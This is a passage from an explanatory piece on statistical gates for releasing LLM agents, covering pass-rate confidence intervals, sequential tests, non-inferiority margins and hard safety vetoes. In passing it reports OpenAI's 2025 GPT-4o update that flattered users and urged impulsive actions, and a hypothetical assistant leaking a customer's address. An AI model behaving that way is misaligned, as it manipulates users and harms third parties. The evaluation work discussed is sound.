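*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds that decision into the gate and adds another possible verdict. AgentAssay is an open-source tool that runs an agent many times on each test scenario. When it checks one version against a minimum pass rate, it returns "pass" if the whole confidence interval lies at or above the minimum, "fail" if the whole interval lies below, and "inconclusive" if the minimum falls inside. With a minimum of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 runs out of 50 gets "inconclusive", because its interval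 extends down to about 79%. At the same 90% success rate, the verdict is still "inconclusive" after 100 runs. After 200, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

When comparing two versions, the tool returns "fail" only if the drop is statistically significant and the measured drop is at least δ, the smallest loss the team considers important. It returns "pass" if the drop is not significant and the run was large enough to have a good chance, such as 90%, of detecting a drop of δ. In all other cases, the result is inconclusive.

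Under AgentAssay's test, a drop this large in the support assistant's totals has about a 9% chance of arising by luck. The test treats the two sets of results as separate samples because Bhardwaj designed it for repeated runs of a single scenario, where there are no cases to pair. If δ is 4 points, the run had only about a 38% chance of detecting a drop of that size, and the verdict is inconclusive. If δ is 10 points, as in Bhardwaj's examples, the chance was about 91%, and the same candidate passes.

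When a result is inconclusive, the program exits with code 2 and a person reviews the change. A team has to configure that code as a warning, or it will block merges like any other failed check.

Under the double condition, the tool returns "fail" for a true drop of exactly δ at most about half the time, no matter how many runs it makes, because the measured drop falls short of δ in about half of such comparisons. Bhardwaj states a guarantee that the tool will detect such a drop at a chosen rate, such as 90%, but the proof covers only the significance condition. A real drop smaller than δ becomes significant with enough runs. It can then no longer pass, but it is still too small to fail, so the result stays inconclusive however much more data the team collects. Comparing the upper bound with minus the margin avoids this permanently inconclusive result, because a drop smaller than the margin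 passes.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Repeated runs of an agent can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that one complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments used much simpler runs, and 7,605 of them cost $227, or about 3 cents each. At either price, finishing a fixed number of runs is wasteful when the outcome is already clear.

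Checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they become significant raises the false-alarm rate. A gate that applies a 5% test after 100 cases, and again after 200 if the first test found nothing, has a false-alarm rate of about 8%. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is designed for stopping early. After each answer, it updates a running total that measures how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another.

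Suppose the team wants to tell a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of blocking at 90% and a 10% chance of passing at 80%. Each answer changes the total as follows:

- a pass adds log(0.80 / 0.90), which is −0.118;
- a failure adds log(0.20 / 0.10), which is +0.693.

The gate passes the candidate when the total falls to log(0.10 / 0.95), or −2.25, and blocks it when the total reaches log(0.90 / 0.05), or +2.89. Between those limits, it runs another case. A candidate that passes its first 20 cases passes the gate, and each failure means it needs about six more passes. A candidate that fails its first five cases is blocked.

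By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 54 answers on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. If the true rate is about 85%, it needs about 80 on average. Some runs go on much longer, so a team will usually want to cap the number of answers. Bhardwaj gives 52 answers at 90% and 34 at 80%, but the formula in *AgentAssay* gives about 54 at 80% too.

Bhardwaj compares these numbers with a conventional test of about 100 runs, 109 in one passage. The standard formula for comparing two versions, which also appears in *AgentAssay*, gives a much larger number:

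(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 215 runs for each version.

About 100 runs is correct for the simpler task of checking one version against a 90% pass rate that the team already knows or has chosen. The sequential test above does the same task, so it is fair to say that it saves roughly half the runs. A team that also has to measure the baseline needs about 430 runs in total with a fixed-size test, more than four times as many.

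In Bhardwaj's experiments, which covered three kinds of agent and four models, the sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100, or 78% fewer. But the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no drop to detect, and 22 is close to the 20 straight passes that the rule needs in the best case. Bhardwaj was also testing his own tool. The results do not show how many runs the test needs, or how often it is wrong, when an agent has got worse.

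*AgentAssay* also reports that a method called behavioral fingerprinting detected changes with 86% power where pass rates detected none. A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers describing a run, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its output was. Since every answer still passed, these were changes in behavior with no measured loss of quality. A team might want to know about them, but a gate that blocked on them would raise false alarms as defined here, unless the answers had also become worse in ways the graders missed. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation.

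A gate can also apply the sequential test to paired results by counting only the cases whose verdict changed. If the candidate is no worse, losses and gains are equally likely. If 10% of verdicts change, a true 4-point drop means that 70% of the changes are losses. Each loss then adds log(0.7 / 0.5), or 0.336, and each gain adds log(0.3 / 0.5), or −0.511. After the 14 losses and 6 gains of the running example, the total is about 1.65, which is between the limits, so the gate would run more cases. On average, this test would need about 230 cases for a candidate that is no worse and about 290 for one that is 4 points worse. A fixed-size paired test with the same error rates needs about 530. The team must have the extra cases available, and the gate must run them in random order, because sorting them by difficulty would bias the result.

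### How often the rule misses a real drop

The main objection to a detected-drop rule is that it passes a candidate whenever the evidence is weak, as it is on most suites. With 200 cases, a standard error of 2.2 points and a one-sided 5% bound, the gate blocks only if the measured drop exceeds about 3.6 points. If a candidate is truly 4 points worse, its measured drop will fall below that threshold by chance about 44% of the time, and the gate will pass it. With the two-sided interval, the gate will pass it 56% of the time.

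The table shows how likely the gate is to block a build at several sizes of true drop, again assuming that 10% of verdicts change and that the team tolerates no drop.

| True drop | 100 cases | 200 cases | 800 cases | Cases needed to block 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 16% | about 23% | about 56% | about 1,540 |
| 3 points | about 25% | about 38% | about 85% | about 680 |
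| 4 points | about 36% | about 56% | about 97% | about 380 |
| 6 points | about 61% | about 86% | over 99% | about 170 |
| 8 points | about 83% | about 98% | over 99% | about 90 |

Reliable detection of a 4-point drop takes almost twice as many cases as the assistant's suite has.

The rule works well for larger failures. Bhardwaj gives the hypothetical example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a provider updates the model without notice. Even without pairing, about 35 cases per version would detect a drop of that size 80% of the time. For a team that mainly fears failures like this one, missing a 3-point drop may be an acceptable tradeoff for a gate that developers trust.

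Tolerating some loss makes the rule more lenient still. With a 2-point margin, the gate blocks only if the upper bound is below −2, which with 200 cases requires a measured drop of about 5.6 points. A candidate that is truly 4 points worse is then blocked only about 23% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,500 cases.

A smaller suite also makes the gate easier for a worse build to pass. The false-alarm rate stays at about 5% whatever the size, so a team that cuts its suite from 200 cases to 100 will see no increase in blocked builds, and may not notice that the chance of catching a 4-point drop has fallen from 56% to 36%. With a fixed allowance, shrinking the suite produces more false alarms, which people will notice. Microsoft's *Statistical Fields*, part of the documentation for a testing tool called waza, includes an example that guards against this loss of sensitivity by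 running each task ten times and rejecting the results if the bootstrap interval is too wide.

The 5% rate is also only a convention, and a team that worries more about missed drops can choose a higher one. With a one-sided false-alarm rate of 20%, a gate using the same 200 cases catches a 4-point drop about 83% of the time, but it also fails one harmless change in five. It then performs roughly like a gate with a 2-point allowance and brings back the distrust that the detected-drop rule was meant to prevent.

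Until a team has more cases or repeats, a pass under this rule is weak evidence that quality has held up. With the two-sided interval, the running example passes even though the true loss could be 8 points. A non-inferiority rule would block that candidate until the team had shown that any loss was small. A team that keeps the detected-drop rule can at least print the interval next to the verdict, so that whoever approves the merge sees "−8.3 to +0.3 points" along with the pass.

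## Requiring evidence that nothing was lost

A non-inferiority rule reverses the burden of proof by keeping the baseline unless the results show that any loss from the candidate is within a set margin. The support assistant's candidate scored 4 points below the baseline, with one-sided 95% bounds on the change at about −7.65 and −0.35 points. If the team had set a 5-point margin before the run, the detected-drop rule would pass the candidate because its true loss could well be smaller than 5 points. The non-inferiority rule would block it because the true loss could also be 7 points.

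### Three rules side by side

Zhang and colleagues write the alternatives as inequalities. D is the measured change in points (candidate minus baseline), ε is the margin, σ is the standard error of the change, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided error rate of 5%.

| Rule | Passes the candidate if | Support assistant, 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | D ≥ −ε | −4 is above −5: pass |
| No detected harm | D + zσ ≥ −ε | −0.35 is above −5: pass |
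| Non-inferiority | D − zσ ≥ −ε | −7.65 is below −5: block |

The point-estimate rule is the same as the fixed allowed drop, and "no detected harm" is the same as the detected-drop rule. The detected-drop rule adds a multiple of the standard error to the measured change, so it gets more lenient as the results get noisier. The non-inferiority rule subtracts the same amount, so it gets stricter.

The table below shows the effect for a 5-point margin, assuming as before that 10% of cases change verdict.

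| Cases | Detected-drop rule passes a build 8 points worse | Non-inferiority rule passes a build that is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 75% | about 47% |
| 200 | about 60% | about 72% |
| 400 | about 38% | about 94% |
| 800 | about 13% | over 99% |

Under the non-inferiority rule, the build that is 8 points worse passes less than 1% of the time at each of these suite sizes. With a smaller suite, the team will therefore block more acceptable builds rather than let more worse ones through.

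### A simulation of harmful releases

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each rule releases a candidate that it should stop. They divided the simulated test into slices, which are subsets of cases defined in advance, such as one language or one task, with 512 examples in each. The tolerated loss was 0.02 on every slice. The candidate's true loss was 0.022 on one slice, just beyond the tolerance, and the candidate was better than the baseline by 0.08 on all the others. They ran 20,000 trials for each number of slices.

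| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority (exact test) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The standard error on each slice was about 0.009, more than four times the 0.002 by which the candidate exceeded its tolerance, so the point-estimate rule did only slightly better than chance. The no-detected-harm rule got worse with more slices because it corrected for multiple tests. Thirty-two tests at 5% each would often raise false alarms, so the rule divided the 5% among the slices, and each slice then needed much stronger evidence of harm to trigger a block.

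The 99.7% figure sounds worse than it is, because a loss of 0.022 would hardly matter when 0.02 is acceptable. A more useful measure is how much the affected slice would have to lose for the rule to catch it even half the time. With 32 slices and the same noise, that loss is about 0.046, more than twice the tolerance. In a separate calculation by Zhang and colleagues, a candidate has a true loss of 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule releases it about 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

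The low release rates for non-inferiority are also expected, since the test is designed to release at most 5% of candidates whose loss exceeds the tolerance. The simulation confirms that the code behaves as the theory predicts on artificial data.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* simulates a more serious loss, in which the candidate was 5 points worse in every group of cases and the tolerated loss was 3 points. With between 20 and 200 cases, a point-estimate rule promoted 29% to 42% of these candidates. The paper's proposed gate uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability of a loss greater than 3 points, and blocks at a threshold of 80%. It still promoted 22% to 35% of them, because it blocks only on strong evidence of harm. A non-inferiority rule would have kept the rate below 5%, but on suites this small it would also have refused most candidates that were no worse.

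### Why every slice can have its own test

A team may want the candidate to be non-inferior on every slice separately. It can test each slice at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, because the candidate must pass all of them. Suppose the candidate is unacceptably worse in Spanish. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the Spanish test, and adding tests for French and German can't raise its chance of getting through the gate. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and the argument holds even if results on the slices are related.

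Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove the same result for experiments at Spotify, where a change ships only if every "guardrail" metric is non-inferior. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) describes the needless correction as widespread. Zhang and colleagues found that applying it, by dividing the 5% among 8 slices, cut the release rate from 69% to 16% for a candidate that was truly 0.01 better on every slice.

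More slices make it harder for a good candidate to pass, because noise can make it fail on any one of them. Schultzberg and colleagues give the example of ten independent guardrails, each with an 80% chance of passing a harmless change. The chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, with 512 examples per slice, the candidate that was better on every slice passed 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with 8 and 24% with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, it passed almost every time, even with 32 slices. It also passed 96% of the time with 32 slices of 512 examples when the slices' results rose and fell together.

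The remedy is to give each test more power. For a harmless change to pass all ten slices 80% of the time, Schultzberg and colleagues would design each test to pass it 98% of the time, which takes about 2.2 times as many cases per slice. With a 5-point margin and 10% of verdicts changing, each slice would need about 550 cases, or 5,500 in all.

### The number of cases needed

Even with a single slice, the main objection to a non-inferiority rule is its cost. If a share d of verdicts change and the candidate is truly no worse, the number of cases needed for a margin m is

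n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / m².

A 5% chance of passing a candidate exactly at the margin gives z₁ = 1.645, and an 80% chance of passing a harmless one gives z₂ = 0.842. The results below use d = 10%.

| Margin | Cases needed to pass a harmless build 80% of the time | Chance that a harmless build passes with 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 250 | about 72% |
| 3 points | about 690 | about 38% |
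| 2 points | about 1,550 | about 23% |
| 1 point | about 6,200 | about 12% |

A detected-drop rule needs nearly the same number of cases to catch a drop of the same size, because ruling out a 2-point loss takes as much precision as detecting one. The two rules differ when the team has too few cases. With a 2-point margin on 200 cases, the assistant's candidate has to score about 1.7 points better than the baseline to pass, so a change that truly improves the assistant by 1 point would pass only about 38% of the time.

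Suppose again that 5 of every 100 changes make the assistant 4 points worse and the other 95 do no harm. With 200 cases and a 2-point margin, the gate blocks nearly all the bad changes and about 73 of the harmless ones. Only about one block in 16 is correct, compared with roughly one in five under the 2-point allowance. If false alarms lead developers to ignore a gate, they would start ignoring this one quickly.

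A suite of 1,550 cases is feasible but too slow for most pull requests. It would take more than two and a half hours at about six seconds a case, the rate in Maiorano's four-week study. If we again assume that answer noise alone changes 6% of verdicts, about 850 cases run four times each would be enough, but that would require 3,400 answers per version instead of 1,550.

A clearly better candidate needs far fewer cases. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, tested an agent that leaves routine decisions to a small model and calls a large one only when needed. On 100 tasks, the agent succeeded at 8 that the large model alone failed, and failed 1 that the large model completed. The lower bound for the change is about +2 points, well above the 2-point loss they allow in comparisons like this. If the agent had only matched the large model, with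 one task gained and one lost, the lower bound would have been about −2.3 points, and 100 tasks would have been too few to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

### When the baseline stays

Zhang and colleagues' proposed procedure discards any candidate that fails the test and keeps the exact baseline in use. They tried it on real data with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each of the ten digits as a slice. In one version of the experiment, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. The candidates were blends of the old and new networks, and their average accuracy was also higher than the baseline's. The candidate still failed the test in all five runs, as it did in an earlier version where further training had made the network worse.

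The cause was a shortage of data, with only 35 to 37 test images per digit. The tolerated loss was 3 points. The researchers used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound that holds for any scores within a known range. With 36 images, the lower bound is about 41 points below the measured change. To pass, the candidate would have had to beat the baseline by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the baseline is already right more than 90% of the time. It would take about 6,660 images per digit to bring the bound within 3 points of the measured change.

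That number is so large in large part because the chosen bound ignores how rarely the two networks disagree. If 10% of verdicts change, the ordinary approximation needs about 300 images for the same precision. But with 36 images, even that approximation would give a bound almost 9 points wide, so most candidates would still have failed under a less cautious method.

Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, apply a non-inferiority rule to systems that look up documents before answering. Their tool returns one of four verdicts:

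- PROMOTE if quality is non-inferior, every hard requirement holds, and the candidate is demonstrably cheaper or faster.
- REJECT if the evidence favors the baseline.
- INCONCLUSIVE if the interval crosses the threshold.
- BLOCK if a fault such as missing or leaked data makes the comparison unusable.

The baseline stays in use under every verdict except the first. Separate verdicts are still useful to the developer, who should repair a rejected candidate but may only need more cases for an inconclusive one.

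In one of their tests, on 249 questions that require combining several documents, the candidate made about two fewer calls per question and cost less, but its quality score fell by 0.041. The tool rejected it, but a point-estimate rule with the same margin would have too, because the measured loss exceeded the margin. This case therefore doesn't show an advantage for non-inferiority. On a set of test cases the researchers assembled, their cautious selection rules blocked 66% of candidates and let no recorded loss through. Rules that chose by cost or speed, or at random, let a loss through in 25% of cases. Krueger and colleagues say that these rates are not estimates for real deployments, and that a gate that blocks too often can keep a costly system in place and encourage people to bypass it.

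Keeping the baseline is only as safe as the baseline itself. If the candidate fixes a known fault, each day spent waiting for more evidence exposes more customers to that fault. If a provider is about to withdraw the old model, the team may soon be unable to keep the baseline at all. A team needs a separate way to approve changes in these cases.

Teams may also be tempted to adjust the prompt after the gate rejects a candidate and try again on the same cases. The 5% guarantee covers only a single candidate chosen in advance. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any of 100 harmful candidates that passed, at least one got through in 97.5% of trials. To prevent baseline creep, they suggest setting a limit on the total loss over successive releases.

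### Where the margin comes from

The non-inferiority rule comes from drug trials. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, researchers often cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) starts from the hypothesis that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, and the trial has to produce enough evidence to reject this. If failing to find a difference were enough, a company could get a useless drug approved by running a trial too small to find one.

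The guidance distinguishes two margins. The larger, M1, is the existing drug's whole effect compared with a placebo, estimated from past trials. A new drug that loses less than this still has some effect. The smaller, M2, is the largest loss that doctors would consider acceptable. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European regulator, gives an example in which past trials put the existing drug's benefit between 10 and 16 points. A margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of that benefit, calculated from the cautious figure of 10.

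A software team can estimate M1 directly, because running a stripped-down assistant on a test suite harms nobody. If the assistant passes 84% of cases with a one-line prompt and 92% with the current one, the current prompt adds 8 points. An 8-point margin would allow a candidate that has lost nearly all of that gain, so 8 points is an upper limit on the margin. The estimate does not show how much of the gain the team can acceptably lose. EMA likewise says of drugs that preserving some fraction of a large effect does not show that losing the rest is acceptable.

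Choosing M2 is a matter of judgment. In comments on the FDA's draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood" and proposed requiring only M1. According to *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials*, most trials report no justification for their margin, and by convention researchers preserve half of the existing drug's effect.

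For a support assistant, the judgment is easier to make in numbers of customers than in percentage points. With 10,000 conversations a month and a 92% pass rate like the suite's, 800 customers get a bad answer. A 5-point margin would allow 1,300, an increase of more than 60%, which someone who agreed to "5 points" might not accept. As *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* explains, researchers can define a margin as a difference or as a ratio. A limit of 25% more failures would mean a margin of 2 points here, but 10 points for a system that fails 40% of the time.

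Once the team sees how many cases a 2-point margin needs, it will be tempted to choose a wider margin that its existing suite has enough cases to test. EMA warns against setting an "arbitrary achievable margin" and says researchers should instead admit that a trial of feasible size cannot show what they hoped. It also strongly discourages choosing or changing the margin after seeing the results.

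Recent AI papers vary in how well they follow this advice:

- *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make structured decisions, uses a margin of 2 points that its authors fixed in advance. They describe it as the smallest that their paired comparison can show, and recommend a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review.
- *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed programming models on 542 tasks with a 3-point margin chosen after seeing the data. It discloses this and reports that the verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is a narrow range.
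- *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators, borrows the practice of preserving half the effect, but never lets the margin fall below twice the standard error of the starting model's score. On a noisier test, this minimum allows a larger loss, which is the weakness that non-inferiority testing is supposed to remove.

Zhang and colleagues advise setting tolerances by how much a loss would matter in use, regardless of the noise. If the team cannot run enough cases to test for a loss of that size, it can accurately report the result as inconclusive.

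With a margin of zero, the rule would require proof that the candidate is better, and an unchanged build would pass only 5% of the time. Some teams want this proof. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a gate for an agent used in credit decisions, which admits a change only if it significantly reduces the kind of error it was meant to fix. The change must also break no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right. The limit is above zero because random variation alone will break a few. A 0.5% limit would be far too strict for the support assistant, because an unchanged build typically loses about 10 of the baseline's 184 passes on a rerun.

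### Non-inferior and still worse

A candidate can be both non-inferior and demonstrably worse. With an 8-point margin, the support assistant's candidate would pass because its lower bound is −7.65, even though its upper bound of −0.35 is below zero, which indicates a real loss. The FDA guidance includes this outcome among its examples of possible trial results. Spotify's full rule blocks such candidates by adding a detected-drop test, under which a change ships only if no metric has significantly deteriorated, even within its margin.

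Whether to add that test depends on what the team gets in return for the loss. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority testing when a new model has advantages that its accuracy score doesn't capture, such as lower cost or a simpler design. Halving the price may justify losing a point of accuracy, but if a reworded prompt saves nothing, a team could reasonably reject it as soon as the evidence shows any loss.

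### Checking that the suite can detect a loss

The non-inferiority rule can also let a worse version through if the test makes every version look alike. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to reveal a real difference its assay sensitivity. EMA explains that a trial without assay sensitivity makes treatments look more similar than they are, which raises the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority. In a trial meant to show that a drug is better, the same defect only makes success less likely.

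If a support assistant's suite contains only easy questions, both versions may pass all 200. The measured change and its standard error under the usual formula are then both zero, and the candidate passes the gate however small the allowed margin is. Krueger and colleagues had a related problem. One of their early results had an interval of zero width, but only because their data repeated one average difference on every row. They later added a check for scores that never vary.

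The EMA prefers drug trials to include a third group of patients on a placebo, to confirm that the trial can distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. A team can run the same check with a deliberately damaged version of its assistant, such as one with the refund policy deleted from its prompt. If that version passes the gate as non-inferior, the suite needs better cases before anyone can rely on a pass.

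## Blocking on any safety-labelled failure

The support assistant's candidate also failed one of the 40 safety-labelled cases. Suppose that in this case a customer asked for another customer's address and the assistant gave it out. If the team combines the 40 cases with the 200 ordinary ones and gates on the overall pass rate, the leak lowers the score by 1/240, or about 0.4 percentage points, the same as a wrong answer about delivery times. A hard safety gate blocks the candidate because of that one answer.

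### What gains elsewhere can pay for

A better candidate might fix 8 of the 16 ordinary cases the baseline fails, break none, and leak the address once. If the baseline passes all 40 safety cases, the combined score rises from 224 to 231 out of 240, or from 93.3% to 96.3%. The paired formula gives a lower bound of about +0.9 points for the change, so even a non-inferiority rule with a margin of zero passes this candidate. The calculation is correct, because the candidate is better on average.

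Pass-rate thresholds and hard safety rules have different mathematical forms. In what follows, xᵢ is 1 if case i passes and 0 if it fails, wᵢ is the weight of case i, and T is the threshold.

- Mean: pass if Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ ≥ T.
- Veto: pass only if xᵢ = 1 for every safety-labelled case.

Under a weighted mean, gains of equal total weight can offset any failure, whereas the veto blocks the build on any safety failure, regardless of gains elsewhere. Giving safety cases more weight does not turn the mean into a veto. Even if the 40 safety cases carried all the weight, one failure would leave a score of 97.5%, well above a 90% bar.

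Testing the safety cases separately for a statistically significant drop would not help much either. With 40 cases and a one-sided 5% rule, a candidate that fixed no previously failing cases would have to newly fail three cases before the bootstrap blocked it, or five before the exact sign test did.

The best argument for the veto is that a single failure shows the candidate can break a safety rule, without anyone having to rely on an estimated pass rate. If the assistant must never give out another customer's address, one transcript of it doing so is enough. The transcript also gives the developer something specific to fix, which a 2-point drop in an average does not.

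In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) apply the same separation to model updates from outside providers. In their example of a coding assistant, database code needs a pass rate above 95%, data files must have a valid format every time, and security tests allow no violations. Breaching any threshold blocks the update until someone reviews it.

### One check as both a weight and a veto

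A team can use an average score to compare versions and still block a build when one component of that score fails. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026), an earlier project than the four-week study described above, combines up to six measures into a weighted score between 0 and 1. Policy compliance has a weight of 0.20 if the team prioritizes cost, 0.25 if it prioritizes risk, and 0.15 if it prioritizes response time. A policy violation also stops the build, whatever the score. One policy rule forbids the assistant from asking for a password.

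The weights alone would give little protection. When response time ranks first, speed has a weight of 0.30, twice that of policy, so a system that broke policy on every request could make up the whole loss by raising its speed score by 0.5.

The harness also leaves missing measures out of the average and lists them next to the score. This is reasonable for a summary but unsafe for a rule that blocks the build. A safety check that did not run has to count as a failure, especially on GitHub, where the merge rule otherwise treats a skipped check as passed.

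Maiorano tested the gate with deliberately damaged prompts on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets, each set drawn from a separate dataset. Removing key safety constraints lowered the policy pass rate from 0.97 to zero on the customer-support tickets and from 0.93 to zero on the IT tickets, and the gate blocked both prompts. Almost any rule would have blocked drops this large, so these tests do not show whether the gate is sensitive to small ones.

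A second prompt, altered to bias the routing of tickets, lowered policy compliance by 0.08 and 0.02, and the gate blocked it too. The smaller drop was on the IT tickets, where compliance fell from 0.933 with the baseline (4 failures in 60 tickets) to 0.915 with the altered prompt (5 in 59). One more failure could easily be chance. The baselines had 2 and 4 policy failures, so a rule that literally blocked on any failure would have blocked them as well. Maiorano did not include a harmless change in this test, and a gate that blocked everything would have produced the same four results.

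The ordinary runs contain a more realistic regression. A revised routing prompt was faster on both datasets and slightly more accurate on the IT tickets, and Maiorano mainly discusses those differences. But across three runs of 200 tickets on each dataset, policy failures rose from 42 to 141 in 1,200. In the average that gives response time the most weight, an increase of that size lowers the score by about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

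### The sycophancy release

A veto covers only failures someone has thought to label. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company already had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the other evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried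 it seemed to like it. The company later said this was the wrong call.

A veto exists to stop popularity from outweighing doubts about behavior in this way. OpenAI said it would now formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative judgments, even when tests with users look good. This policy is broader than an any-failure rule because a tester's unease can count, but it is less definite because OpenAI did not say how many failed cases would stop a launch. An automatic veto based on the existing test cases would not have caught the update, because none of them tested for sycophancy.

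### How often the rule blocks an unchanged system

Suppose each of the assistant's 40 safety cases fails 0.5% of the time, under both the baseline and the candidate. All 40 pass with probability 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, so the gate blocks an unchanged system in about 18% of builds. Adding cases or repeats increases the rate of these false blocks.

| Failure rate of each case | 40 cases, run once | 40 cases, run three times | 100 cases, run once |
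|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4% of builds blocked | about 11% | about 10% |
| 0.5% | about 18% | about 45% | about 39% |
| 1% | about 33% | about 70% | about 63% |
| 2% | about 55% | about 91% | about 87% |

With 40 cases run once each, keeping these blocks below 5% requires each case to fail no more than about once in 780 runs on average.

Although these blocks are false alarms, the assistant did give a harmful answer, and the team has learned something about its product. That is a fair point in the rule's favour, but blocking the merge does not protect customers from a fault that the version in use already has. The team should run the failed case on the baseline too and, if it fails there, open an urgent repair that does not depend on whether this change is merged.

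Suppose 2 of every 100 changes introduce a fault that makes one safety case fail every time, and the rest are harmless. If each case otherwise fails 0.5% of the time, the gate blocks both faulty changes and about 18 harmless ones, so only about one block in ten comes from a new fault.

### How often refusals flip

The 0.5% figure is an assumption, and measured rates of inconsistency can be much higher. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each of four temperature settings. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature zero, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests received more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature one, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

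Part of this variation came from the judge. One model gave identical answers all five times on 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. Part also came from using three labels, when a gate needs only pass or fail. Across all 20 runs of each request, 24.9% of requests changed label on average. That fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for a support assistant built on a much larger model. They are still a good reason to measure how often the assistant's own labels change before letting a failed safety case block a build.

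*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found the same problem in the total score of a safety benchmark. It ran the benchmark five times on the same model and concluded that a lucky or unlucky run could change how a researcher interprets the result.

Larsen suggests one run per request at temperature zero, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones. Larsen based these numbers on how often a smaller sample gives the same majority label as the full set. But a hard gate should fail a model that complies with a harmful request in two runs out of five, even though the majority label is refusal.

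### What a clean result proves

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at the 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Forty clean runs are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 7%. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes 299 clean runs, and under 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures assume that the cases resemble a random sample of the requests that matter. Safety cases are usually known attacks and past incidents, so a clean result shows only that the candidate did not repeat those failures in the runs tested, even if each of the 40 cases was run eight times.

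Repeated runs help find a case that fails only occasionally. If a case fails 10% of the time, one run has a 10% chance of catching the failure, three runs have a 27% chance, and ten runs have a 65% chance. A 95% chance takes 29 runs. Because so many runs are needed, most teams will want to run each safety case once on every change and many times overnight, accepting that the nightly run may find a fault after the merge.

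### Retries that hide failures and reruns that measure them

Retrying a failed case until it passes hides safety failures as easily as ordinary ones. With up to three tries, an assistant that leaks an address in three out of ten conversations passes the test in 97% of builds.

Rerunning a failed safety case can provide evidence if the first failure stays on the record. Suppose the gate reruns each failed case ten times and blocks the build if any rerun fails. For an unchanged system with 40 cases that each fail 0.5% of the time, this reduces the share of blocked builds from 18% under the strict rule to about 1%. A case that fails 30% of the time still blocks about 29% of builds, down from 30%, while one that fails 10% of the time blocks about 6.5%, down from 10%.

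The drawback of letting clean reruns clear a failure is that the team knowingly releases a candidate it has seen fail once. That may be acceptable for a rude reply, but a team that considers a single leaked address unacceptable should not let ten clean reruns clear it, because a leak that happens once in 200 conversations would usually not show up in ten reruns. That team can use reruns only to help diagnose the fault. An automatic retry is harmless when the service timed out and returned no answer, because there was no behavior to judge.

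### Labels, checks and overrides

A long list of safety cases makes the veto noisy, so only cases serious enough to justify a veto should carry the label. Larsen's results suggest that a case also needs a clear right answer. On one model, 89% of requests about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Reasonable people disagree about how much of a song a model may quote, so a pass rate suits cases on that boundary better than a veto.

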